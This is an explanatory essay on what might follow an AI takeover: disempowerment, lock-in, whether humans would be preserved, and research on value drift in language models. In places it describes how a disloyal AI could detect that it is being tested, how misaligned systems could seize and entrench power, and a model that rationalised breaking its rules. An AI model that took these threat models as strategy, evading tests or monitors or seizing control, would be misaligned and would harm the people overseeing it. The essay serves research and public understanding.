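# Human influence after an AI takeover: lock-in, preservation and what might follow

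## What do takeover, preservation and lock-in mean?

In an AI takeover, AI systems seize effectively all power over the world from humans. Most writing on the subject is about how likely a takeover is and how to prevent it. A smaller body of work is about what would happen afterwards if humans survived, including whether the AI would preserve them and whether their wishes would still affect anything. Nobody has observed a takeover, so the evidence consists of arguments about what powerful agents would have reason to do, and rough estimates that individual researchers have attached to those arguments.

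In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales considers a world in which AI systems run the galaxy except for the Earth, which humans govern. People have food, medicine and long lives. They argue about schools and hold elections that count. The AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a civilisation of their own, and no human has any say in what they build.

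These people may have lost very little in daily life, but they have lost their part in deciding where civilisation goes. With it they have lost nearly all of the cosmic endowment, which is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Vladimir Nesov's essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the reachable universe at about 4 billion galaxies. He thinks the loss would eventually affect ordinary lives too, because a tiny share of matter limits how far anyone can grow and how long a society can last once resources run down. Bales leaves somewhat open whether to call such people disempowered at all, because he finds that question hard to separate from how bad their situation is.

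### Takeover and disempowerment

The AI in these arguments is usually a superintelligence, meaning an AI system or group of systems far more capable than any human or human organisation at nearly every task. It is also usually misaligned, meaning its aims conflict with what its developers and users intended. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt uses "takeover" for cases where misaligned AIs end up seizing effectively all the power of Earth-originating civilisations. He excludes cases where the AIs got that power by paying or trading with humans and then largely kept their side of the deal, and cases where digital descendants of humans hold an appreciable share of the power.

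This definition of takeover excludes deals that the AI honours. Suppose humans let an AI run the economy in return for a guarantee that they keep Earth, and the AI keeps its word for ever. That world could look exactly like the one above to the people living in it. It still wouldn't count as a takeover, because humans gave up power on agreed terms and the AI keeps to them.

Disempowerment is the loss of the ability to determine, alone or jointly, how society develops, and it is permanent if the ability never returns. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, tie permanence to the absence of any realistic means of restoring that influence, and they note that survival and material prosperity are compatible with it. (The word also has a much smaller use: *Who's in Charge?* (2026) applies it to single chats with AI assistants that leave a user with, say, a distorted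 picture of reality.)

The loss could be sudden, as when AI systems outmanoeuvre human institutions in a coordinated betrayal, or it could be gradual. In a summary reprinted in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that humans could lose influence step by step as machines outcompete them in almost every social function, without any AI seizing power.

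*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that control is always relative to some person or group and at some level. The people on Bales's Earth, for example, control their schools but not the galaxy. Humans could also lose control through severe enough disruption, without any AI gaining it.

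### Must humans lose power when AI gains it?

Bales thinks the simplest argument that humans lose power if AI systems gain it is invalid, because the meaning of "power" changes partway through the argument.

Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Power-to is the ability to do a broad range of things oneself. When one party holds illegitimate power over another, which Bales calls domination, somebody always loses. Several people can gain power-to at once. For example, a researcher who develops a cure for cancer gains it from the resulting wealth, and patients gain it from better health. The standard reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, energy and computers help with almost any goal. This is a reason to expect them to seek power-to, but it doesn't yet show that anyone else ends up with less.

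Even power-over can be harmless and need not disempower the people subject to it. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides who trains and who plays, with the team's consent and for the players' good.

To rebuild the argument, Bales first distinguishes the kinds of loss that humans might suffer. Besides domination, these include incapacitation, where people can no longer get food and shelter, form friendships or build a decent life, and disenfranchisement, where humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. The people in the opening case are disenfranchised even though they have decent lives.

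AI systems might bring these losses about by controlling people directly, either to use their labour or to stop them from shutting the system down or building a rival. This would make sense only for systems in a middle range of capability, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak system can't control humans, and a very strong one would gain little from human labour and face little threat from angry humans. It is unclear whether this range exists. Even within it, an AI system might do better by trading with humans than by using force. Humans would plausibly retaliate against an attack, using whatever AI systems they still controlled, and if several AI systems were competing for power, humans might find allies among them.

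In the other route, an AI takes land, factories and energy for its own purposes, including some that humans depend on to live, without needing to control anyone. The outcome depends almost entirely on how large the AI's goals are. A system whose goal is to give advice on one stock trade within the next minute needs very little, while one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit or end date, could use almost anything.

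Bales concludes that radical disempowerment requires extremely strong assumptions about AI, that existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative, and that the matter remains unsettled. But he is considering AI that gains *substantial* power. Assuming a takeover in Greenblatt's sense removes much of this doubt, because "effectively all power" includes the power to shape civilisation. The definition therefore implies disenfranchisement. It also more or less implies domination, in the weak sense that the AI could force people to do things. It doesn't imply incapacitation, because it leaves open whether people could still live well.

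Bales suggests that humans might keep the Earth because they have weapons that would survive a first attack and are destructive enough that seizing the planet isn't worth the risk. An AI deterred by such weapons arguably doesn't hold effectively all power yet, so his own example looks more like an incomplete takeover.

### What counts as preservation

Preservation means that the AI keeps humanity in existence, whether as living people, as digital minds or as stored data from which people could be restored. According to the Redwood Research notes, an AI with only a very slight wish to keep humans alive might boil the oceans, destroy the biosphere and keep people in a shelter. Or it might scan their brains and run them as uploads (digital copies of human minds that run on computers). Saving the Earth as it is would take more resources than saving human bodies, which would take more than running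 uploads.

Greenblatt counts an uploaded person as having survived if they agreed to it or would be fine with it on reflection. He counts them as dead if they would object on reflection, or if the AI rewired their brain to approve of it. The discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* raises an option that would take even fewer resources, in which the AI keeps only genetic data and Internet archives and restarts humanity once that is no longer inconvenient. Everyone alive would die, though humanity would arguably survive in some sense. One commenter there cares about the continuation of his own first-person experience, so a close copy of him wouldn't be enough.

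An AI might preserve people because it cares about them a little, or because another party, possibly a distant one, gives it an incentive to. Some researchers think this incentive could come from acausal trade, which is cooperation between parties that cannot communicate, each acting on its prediction of what the other would do. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would lead to literal extinction about 25% of the time, though he labels this guess very speculative.

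### What lock-in closes off

Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. This definition follows *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), which uses "AGI", artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. The paper's examples of lock-in include extinction and a wave of space settlement in which independent groups leave in different directions and nobody can ever coordinate them again.

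The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier described lock-in as the point where key aspects of civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it requires specifying who would make the changes and what options they have, which is difficult when some of the agents were created to dislike certain changes. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill makes the related point that in some of the central cases the rulers could alter the order at any time but never do.

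A permanent AI order might be like that, held in place only by an AI whose goals stay the same. Technological maturity and defence-dominance would make it easier to maintain. Technological maturity means that nearly every useful technology has been discovered, so no new invention disrupts the order. Defence-dominance means that holding territory or resources is much easier than taking them, so whoever has a star system at the start can expect to keep it.

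Lock-in and disempowerment can occur separately, though they are easy to confuse. An AI could take over without having settled what it wants, in which case humans would be powerless but the future would not yet be locked in. Lock-in could also occur without disempowerment. Finnveden and colleagues mention an institution whose values depend on the decisions of certain people and can't be changed in any other way. If those people were human, the order would be locked in and humans would have a permanent role in steering it.

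### Who survives, how they live, what they can change

Survival, comfort and influence after an AI takeover are separate questions. Lists of possible futures often sort them by how the AI treats people. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026), for example, includes "benevolent dictator" and "zookeeper". People might live far more pleasantly under the dictator than in the zoo but have equally little power to change things in either.

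| Outcome | Who survives | How well they live | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nobody | There is no life to assess | Nothing, unless the AI carries out a plan that humans left behind |
| Humans kept only as data | Nobody living; genomes, brain scans or archives remain | No life until the AI restores someone | Nothing; the AI alone decides whether to restore anyone |
| A small reserve | Some people, in a shelter or enclosure, or as uploads | Safe and fed, perhaps cramped, with the natural world outside possibly gone | Their own affairs inside the reserve, as far as the AI allows |
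| Comfortable but permanent disempowerment | Most people and their descendants | Possibly better than today | Life on Earth; nothing beyond it, and no way back to a larger say |
| Shared power | Humans and their descendants, some of them perhaps far more capable than people now | Depends partly on their own choices | A lasting share in the decisions that shape civilisation |

Showing that an AI would keep humans alive and well gets us from the top of the table to the fourth row, but not to the fifth. In another essay, *Levels of Doom*, Nesov complains that debates about AI risk constantly blur this line, with people rebutting extinction and thinking they have rebutted disempowerment too. His standard for avoiding disempowerment is demanding. Biological humans who want to become much more than human would get the resources and freedom to do so, under their own direction and with no hard ceiling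 on how much they matter in the long run. If the AI let some people grow powerful but kept them in what he calls "ornamental roles", that wouldn't meet his standard.

After a takeover, power could be shared only if the AI gave some of it back. The kind of influence humans might have over that decision is therefore important.

### Three kinds of influence

Independent leverage is influence that rests on something the AI needs, fears or is bound by, regardless of what it thinks of humans. Train drivers who threaten to strike have this kind of leverage, because the railway company has to negotiate even if it detests them. Human weapons that could survive a first attack would also count.

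Granted influence is influence that humans have only because the AI chooses to give weight to what they want. Parents grant a six-year-old this kind of influence when they let her pick the holiday destination. She can't enforce her choice, and they can still change their minds.

Prearranged influence comes from what humans built, agreed or committed to before they lost control. For example, a woman's will can ensure that after her death her money pays for her nephew's schooling and not for his car. Similarly, Bales notes that even after human extinction, AI systems might carry out a human plan, and humanity would then, in a sense, be directing civilisation.

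Prearranged and granted influence can overlap. A will works because a court enforces it, and a human plan would similarly need either a constraint that the AI can't escape or a disposition in the AI to honour the plan. If developers trained an AI to care what people want and some of that training survived the takeover, the resulting human influence would have been arranged in advance, but the AI would still be granting it day to day.

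Being looked after is different from having influence. A well-kept dog gets food, walks and a vet, but its owner decides all of it by her own idea of what is good for dogs. *On Controllability of AI (2020)* applies this point to a friendly superintelligence that knows better than people do what will make them happy and safe, and says that such an AI is in control. A rough test is whether the AI would have done the same thing if people had wanted something different. If so, people were cared for but had no influence over the AI.

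Care starts to become influence when the AI gives weight to what people choose, including choices it would not have made for them. The step from one to the other may be small. A commenter on Nesov's baseline essay argues that comfortable disempowerment is a fragile balance, because if the AI valued humans slightly less they would die out, and if it valued them slightly more their opinions and preferences would begin to carry some weight, which would be "actual power sharing".

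Republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy, would not count even this as freedom. According to *Digital Domination* (2025), a stronger party dominates a weaker one when it can interfere at its own discretion and without having to answer for it. In Philip Pettit's image, which the paper quotes, freedom requires open doors and also "no doorkeeper who can close a door" with little or no loss. Influence that an AI grants always leaves the AI able to close the door. If humans had leverage, or the AI had made a commitment it could not break without significant loss, the AI would lose something by closing it.

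Human influence can also be limited to one place. On Bales's Earth, people's choices determine what happens on the planet, which is real influence even if it exists only because the AI systems permit it. People would influence the wider civilisation only if the AI systems built at least something elsewhere in the galaxy differently because humans had asked them to.

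## Could an order set up by AI last for millions of years?

What an AI allows humans matters more the longer the arrangement lasts. No human government has lasted even 100,000 years, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Such an institution would have to preserve a detailed statement of its goal in full, get AI systems to carry it out faithfully, and survive disasters and enemies.

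Finnveden and colleagues argue that people could build lasting institutions using AI that does what they intend, but they only briefly discuss whether anyone would. They explicitly set aside the question of stability after an AI takeover, so applying their argument to an AI that has seized power takes extra steps, some of which are shaky.

### Why past regimes ended

All past regimes have changed or fallen, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that this is weaker evidence about future regimes than it seems, because the usual causes depended on conditions that AI could remove.

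| Cause | Past case | What AI could remove | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years | Foreign powers, if one AI rules everywhere | Aliens, and rival AIs if power is divided |
| Ageing and succession | New leaders changed the direction of the Soviet Union and communist China | The need for an heir, since software doesn't age and copies easily | The risk in moving to more capable systems |
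| Revolt | Soldiers or police join a coup, or stand aside and let it happen | Reliance on human soldiers, police and officials | Disloyal AI systems |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | Upheaval from inventions, once nothing important is left to invent | Inventions made before that point |

It isn't clear how much each cause mattered. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. If Sandberg is right, ending ageing would do little by itself, and most of the extra stability would have to come from loyal AI systems replacing the people who might otherwise turn on the ruler.

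Foreigners can also unsettle a regime without invading it. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. If an AI ruled the whole world, there would be no outside society to compare with.

### Storing a goal

Writing preserves what people said but not how they would have judged new cases. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that new technology has created. An institution with AGI could do better by storing a whole mind, either an upload or an AI that had spent a long time learning the goal and discussing difficult cases with whoever set it. When a new dilemma came up, the institution could run the stored mind and ask it.

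The stored mind is a very long string of bits, and hardware occasionally flips one. Suppose the institution keeps three copies, each with an independent 1% chance of having corrupted a given bit, and trusts whatever value most copies show. The vote goes wrong only if at least two copies are corrupt:

- Exactly two corrupt: 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 = 0.000297
- All three corrupt: 0.01³ = 0.000001
- Total: 0.000298, or about 0.03%

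Two extra copies therefore cut the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3,400. With five copies it would be about 1 in 100,000. A mind contains so many bits that even that rate would leave many errors, but the institution could add more copies and repair them regularly. It could also use more efficient codes than repetition. A theorem in information theory shows that a good enough code can make errors in a long message as rare as you like while adding only a fixed proportion of extra storage.

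Errors are also a problem when running the mind, because one wrong step can spoil all the later ones. The simplest remedy is to run each part of the computation on several machines and pass on the most common answer. The extra hardware grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length, so each thousandfold increase in length adds the same amount of hardware.

All of this assumes that errors are independent. A meteorite that hits a data centre destroys every bit there, however well engineers encoded them. The institution would therefore keep copies in many places, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

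Finnveden and colleagues call this part of the argument solid, and the mathematics behind it is standard. But the mathematics guarantees only that the stored goal survives, not that an AI reading the goal in 900,000 years will act on it as the order's founders would have wanted.

### Carrying the goal out

Nobody has solved the alignment problem, which is how to get AI to pursue an intended goal. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version of it. The institution would only need to align human-level AI, and it could use slow and expensive methods because it could stop anyone else from using unaligned AI.

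Even an AI that starts with the right goal could lose it, because acting competently requires learning, which changes the system. An AI's values might be spread through its network, as human values seem to be spread across habits, intuitions and ways of thinking. That would make them harder to preserve than a goal stored in a separate component that learning never changed. Goals also depend on concepts, so an AI with the goal of protecting people might act very differently after revising its idea of what a person is.

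Finnveden and colleagues suggest ways for an institution to keep to its original goals even if individual AI systems sometimes drift from them. Suppose an AI that has spent ten years designing power stations proposes a radical change. The institution could ask a fresh copy of the original system, with much less of that experience, to check the proposal. It could also start several such copies, give them the relevant information in different orders and see whether they agree. For routine jobs, it could reset AI systems to a tested state every day so that they never have time to drift far.

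Testing could miss a disloyal system that behaved perfectly until it saw something the testers couldn't produce, such as the prime factors of a number too large for anyone to factorise. The factors would be easy to check, and would show the system that it wasn't being tested. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising systems whenever such an input appears, and inspecting their internal computations for signs of disloyal plans. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to devote large resources could develop AGI transparent enough for this.

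If some argument kept corrupting the systems exposed to it, the institution could ban the argument. It could even halt all philosophy and technological development. A civilisation that did this might last for millions of years on Earth, but it could be stuck there when the Sun made the planet uninhabitable. If careful reflection leads every kind of mind towards similar values, perhaps because there are moral truths to discover, only institutions that refused to reflect in this way could keep very different values.

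The researchers are less sure of this part of the argument than of the rest. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift. Majority votes among AI systems also offer weaker protection than majority votes among bits, because copies of one system share its weaknesses. An argument that misled one copy might well mislead them all.

### Surviving disasters and enemies

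For an order to have a 50% chance of lasting a million years, how small must its yearly risk of failure be? If the risk *p* is the same every year, the chance of surviving a million years is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself a million times. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives:

*p* ≈ ln 2 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.0000007

To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an order set up by AI would need to keep its risk of collapse to about 7 in 10 million per year. A regime with a 1% yearly risk has an even chance of falling within 69 years.

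Natural disasters might not be much of an obstacle. Toby Ord has estimated the risk that they permanently destroy human civilisation at around 1 in 10,000 per century, or roughly 1 in a million per year. At that rate, even a civilisation as vulnerable as today's would have about a 37% chance of surviving a million years. Machines should do better, because they don't catch biological diseases and could use nuclear power or stored energy to survive the darkness after a large asteroid impact or volcanic eruption.

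The yearly risk from drift, revolt and war is much harder to estimate. Nobody can measure whether it would be 7 in 10 million, in which case the order would last a million years, or 7 in 1,000, in which case it would last about a century.

When discussing enemies, Finnveden and colleagues assume a "dominant institution" that has an uncontested military and economic lead, can make as many loyal AI systems as it likes, and tries to stay in power. It could assign a loyal AI to watch each human. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that was probably similar to or greater than a human brain's, and they expect the price to keep falling.

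This much surveillance would probably be excessive. The institution would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or leaving to settle space without permission. It would have little reason to police opinions, because people's dislike wouldn't endanger it if they had no means to act on it. It could even prevent revolutions and still let people change the system by voting.

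### How short control becomes long control

MacAskill's essay for Forethought adds several mechanisms that could make the effects of early events permanent. He writes mostly about human rulers, though some of the mechanisms would suit an AI better.

One reason such an order could last is the ability to design successors. Parents have never been able to determine their children's values, so each generation has had a chance to change course. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks the same may become possible for biological children. A dictator who could do this wouldn't need much surveillance, because the population would sincerely support him. An AI could also keep humans alive while breeding or engineering them to be content with its rule.

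Rulers could also modify themselves. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who makes his faith so certain that no evidence could shake it. Digital minds could do this more easily than biological ones, because they could edit the code or network weights that store their beliefs and preferences. An AI worried that its goals would drift might edit itself early, before it had thought much about whether those goals were good.

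Castles and trenches once favoured defenders, but new weapons eventually overcame them. At technological maturity, no new weapon would appear to end defenders' advantage, so the first division of the stars could be close to final, apart from gifts and trades. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output could send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots, which would build an industrial base and then listen for further instructions. Dividing the stars by "finders keepers" would favour whoever was strongest at the time, and auctioning them would favour the richest. After an AI takeover, the AI would choose the rule or take everything.

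A ruler who starts with temporary control could still make it permanent. MacAskill describes a government that can expect to hold power for 10 years and uses that time to secure the next 20, then uses those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could come well before anyone had the technology for permanent control.

Seventeen periods, each twice as long as the one before, add up to more than a million years. If the government has a 95% chance of surviving each period, its chance of surviving all seventeen is about 42%. If it learns from experience and halves its risk of failure each period, starting from 5%, the chance rises to about 90%. These percentages are only illustrations, but they show that the government could start with a yearly risk above 7 in 10 million if it kept getting safer as the periods got longer.

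Finnveden and colleagues also think lock-in could be gradual. Rulers could spread the cost over time, improve their technology as they went, and decide later what to make permanent. Rival powers might achieve something similar through a treaty that AI systems enforced.

### Would it work for an AI that had taken over?

An AI that had taken over would start with several of these advantages. It wouldn't age, it could copy itself, and it wouldn't depend on human soldiers. It would already have goals of some kind, so it also wouldn't need to solve the alignment problem in the form humans face.

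An AI that took over might still have to solve the alignment problem for its successors. A takeover by misaligned AI would mean that humans had tried and failed to give a more capable system the goals they intended, and the AI could fail in the same way when it built something more capable than itself. It could avoid the problem for a while by making only copies of itself. Or it could improve in small steps, with many existing systems checking each slightly stronger one, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest. Both approaches are slow, but moving slowly is much safer for an AI without rivals.

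A takeover could leave several AI systems sharing or contesting power. One that resets its workers every day and bans risky research might keep its values for longer than a neighbour that does neither, but it might also fall behind and lose a war. Finnveden and colleagues expect competition to matter less once AI systems can pursue power equally well whatever their ultimate goals are, because no set of values would then have much of an advantage. This seems right about ultimate goals, but the precautions themselves would still slow an AI down, so one with strong rivals might have to choose between keeping its values and keeping power. That choice would be easier if defence were much easier than attack, because a slower power could still hold its territory.

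Even if permanent rule were feasible, an AI that hadn't settled what it wanted might not lock anything in. The main reason to expect lock-in anyway is that power helps with almost any goal, so most rulers have a reason to keep it. Stable states also become more likely over time. If there were a constant 0.1% chance each year of entering a state that nothing could end, the chance of having entered one would be about 63% after 1,000 years and over 99% after 5,000. But this calculation assumes that such states exist, which the doubts about drift call into question.

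The published estimates are personal judgements. Finnveden and colleagues think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if aliens don't interfere, and that the general case for this justifies a probability of at least 20%. MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future will be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. None of these figures is the probability that an AI which had seized power would lock in its rule.

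### Do today's models keep their trained values?

Experiments on current language models provide some indirect evidence about drift. Researchers train a model to have certain values, then train it further and check whether those values remain. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the values persisted through later training in some experiments and faded or disappeared in others.

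Training a model on unrelated material can weaken its values. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers took models that had been trained to hold certain values and trained them further on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. The models then scored lower on tests of those values, and the success rate of one kind of attempt to make them break their safety rules rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. This would be expected if values are spread through a network along with everything else it has learned. However, the damage was easy to repair. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry material brought the success rate back to about 2% and restored most of the lost performance.

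Values that a model learns early seem harder to change. According to *Value Drifts* (2025), a model's values form mostly while it learns to imitate example answers, and later training on people's preferences between answers changes them little. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, gave models political leanings by training them on survey answers typical of Democrats or Republicans, then tried to remove the leanings. A second round of imitation training on a balanced set of answers worked. Training on balanced pairs of better and worse answers left the leanings nearly unchanged. Under some training sequences that included reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its answers, no mixture of opinions returned certain models to neutral.

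Liu and colleagues also told models to ignore their earlier instructions and give the other party's answer. In one set of tests, this changed 58% of the relevant answers from models that had been neutral throughout training, but only 14% from consistently Democratic models and 2% from consistently Republican ones. Models with similar final scores could differ a lot in how easily their answers changed, depending on what they had learned first.

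Other experiments train models directly against their values. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models to give bad medical advice. One of the models had previously received rewards for traits such as honesty and caution. On a general alignment test scored from 0 to 1, its score fell by 0.07, while the comparison model's fell by 0.46. The comparison model had received no reinforcement learning at all, so the extra resistance might have come from reinforcement learning in general and not from the beneficial traits. The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

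Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found less resistance to later training. Some of the character they had trained into a model survived when they rewarded it for breaking its rules, but the model still learned the bad behaviour, often reasoning that the rules didn't cover the case at hand. The interpretation of a very old order's founding goal might drift in much the same way, even if the wording never changed.

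*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) also offers evidence that the way a model is trained affects how well its behaviour lasts. One model studied documents about its intended values before learning from examples, while another learned only from examples. The first lost much less of the behaviour during harmless later training. The researchers ran this comparison only once, so the result could be a fluke.

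Drift can also happen within a single task, without any change to the model's weights. In *Technical Report* (2025), researchers gave AI agents a goal to pursue over more than 100,000 tokens (the short chunks of text that models process). Every agent drifted more in long tasks that required it to adapt, and under pressure from competing goals. This seemed to be partly because agents increasingly copied patterns from earlier in the task. Resetting a system to a fresh state should help with this kind of drift, which gives some support to the precautions that Finnveden and colleagues propose.

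Liu and colleagues had the politically slanted models answer ordinary questions in mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up some of their teachers' leanings in every combination the team tested, even though the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. So values can pass from one AI to another without anyone intending it. But the transfer was only partial, and because the students were smaller than their teachers, the result may not apply to an AI building a successor far more capable than itself.

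In all these experiments humans controlled the training, while an AI in power would control its own. The "values" were survey answers and test behaviour, which may be much shallower than the goals of an AI capable of taking over the world. Still, the results suggest that an AI's values wouldn't stay stable automatically. Ordinary learning can erode trained values, and checks and repairs help preserve them.

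### Lock-in that nobody intends

An order could also become entrenched by accident. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study a feedback loop between language models and their users. The model learns what people believe, repeats it to them with an air of authority, and then learns from their strengthened beliefs. The paper uses "lock-in" more narrowly than Finnveden and colleagues do, to mean that a belief becomes dominant and hard to dislodge.

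In their mathematical model, an AI and a group of users try to estimate some unknown number. Each user makes noisy measurements and also listens to the AI, whose view comes from the users. The users treat the AI as an independent source, so they count their own evidence again each time it comes back to them. If *N* is the number of participants including the AI, *λ*₁ is how much the AI trusts each user and *λ*₂ is how much each user trusts the AI, then the group is certain to miss the truth when:

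(*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ > 1

The left-hand side is roughly the factor by which old evidence gains weight each time it travels from the users to the AI and back. If it is above 1, the weight of old evidence grows exponentially while new measurements accumulate at a steady rate, so chance errors from the beginning outweigh everything learned later. If it is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the truth. With 100 users, trust levels just above 0.1 on both sides are enough to push the factor above 1. Qiu and colleagues note that people may give less weight to an opinion that comes from a larger group, so having many users doesn't guarantee lock-in.

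They also ran a simulation in which 100 AI agents played people with opinions on contested topics such as population decline. The agents repeatedly consulted an AI "authority" that got its views from them. On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one extreme. This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language, but the agents were language models following instructions and had no new evidence from the world to correct them.

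The data from real users are less clear. Qiu and colleagues analysed about a year of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT, measuring the variety of ideas in what people wrote. On moral, political and religious topics, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at each of three dates when a new version arrived. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and aren't sure why the drops occurred.

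The general form of their theorem applies to any group of agents, including one made up only of AI systems. This is a problem for the majority votes that are supposed to catch drift, because voting works when errors are independent, and AI systems that constantly learn from one another could all become very confident in the same error. An AI order might then preserve a mistake that none of its members had chosen to keep, unless it isolated some of them from the rest.

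### What could reopen a settled order

Humans might not be able to use any of these openings, or even survive some of them, but each could end an order that had looked permanent:

- Aliens could arrive with equal or greater power. Finnveden and colleagues consider this the likeliest way for a very long lock-in to end, though the models they cite put first contact billions of years away. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will leave only a few dozen nearby galaxies within reach, and a ruler that held all of them would never meet an outsider again.
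- A single hack or hidden flaw could disable every copy of the ruling AI at once. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about threats from inside, because a highly centralised world might be vulnerable to attacks that a more divided one would survive.
- The AI's values could change too slowly for its checks to notice, especially if the systems doing the checking were changing in the same direction.
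- A more capable successor could turn out to have different goals and take over in its turn.
- Distant colonies could grow apart. Messages between star systems take years, and a procedure for settling disputes only helps if both sides have kept it.
- Before technological maturity, an unexpected weapon could make conquest easy again.
- Energy and usable matter will eventually run out. An order that never left Earth would have much less time, since complex life there will probably die out in one to two billion years and the Sun will later consume the planet.
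- The AI could change the order deliberately, because it had left some questions open from the start, or because further thought changed its mind about what it wanted.

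## Would an AI that had taken over keep humans alive?

Humans can't influence a lasting AI order unless the AI keeps them in existence. Researchers who disagree sharply about whether it would do so agree that keeping people alive would take very little of a superintelligence's resources, and that a superintelligence with no reason to do it wouldn't. They disagree about how likely the AI is to have a reason, and about what exactly it would then keep.

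### What keeping people would cost

Keeping humans alive would hinder an AI mainly by delaying its spread through space. Because space is expanding, galaxies keep moving out of reach, so an AI that starts later can reach fewer of them. If it built up industry on Earth as fast as possible, it would probably boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for energy and material. To spare people, it would have to slow down for a while, for example to get them into shelters.

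In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that keeping people physically alive would delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the AI would give up well under a billionth of the resources it would eventually control. Preserving the Earth would mean giving up more, though probably still under a billionth, while keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth.

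As a rough check, one estimate in the discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is that an AI would lose a galaxy for every few years of delay. If "a few" means three, the AI would lose a third of a galaxy out of about 4 billion for each year of delay, or roughly 1 part in 12 billion.

In a comment on Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a similar range, guessing that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. All these figures are guesses about an industrial expansion that nobody knows how to carry out, and they assume the AI is patient.

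### The sunlight argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks the low price settles nothing. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson sphere. To keep Earth alive, it would have to leave a hole. The share of sunlight it would give up is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit. With *R* as Earth's radius and *d* as its distance from the Sun:

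π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is 4.5 parts in 10 billion. Yudkowsky puts the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault at $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is about $77, and Arnault won't send you that just because he could easily afford it. Even if he spent his whole fortune at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about 2.2 billion purchases. There are many more things than that to spend $77 on, so any particular one would probably get nothing.

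Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about energy in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A person runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts. The AI would supply this only if it preferred keeping them alive to everything else it could do with that power. Leaving a gap in its solar collectors for sunlight to reach Earth would also take some effort. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth does, so the gap wouldn't stay in line with the planet unless the AI kept adjusting it. The collectors' waste heat would also cook Earth unless the AI directed it elsewhere.

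The sunlight figure is a share of one star's output, so it isn't comparable with Greenblatt's, which is a share of everything the AI could ever reach. Compared with 4 billion galaxies, even the whole Sun is worth much less than a month's head start. Christiano also thinks that pollution and heat from rapid industrial growth are a more plausible threat to people than a Dyson sphere. But Yudkowsky's objection to the claim that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone simply because the solar system is so big still holds with the corrected number, because an AI that is indifferent to humans has no reason to give up even a small share of its resources for them.

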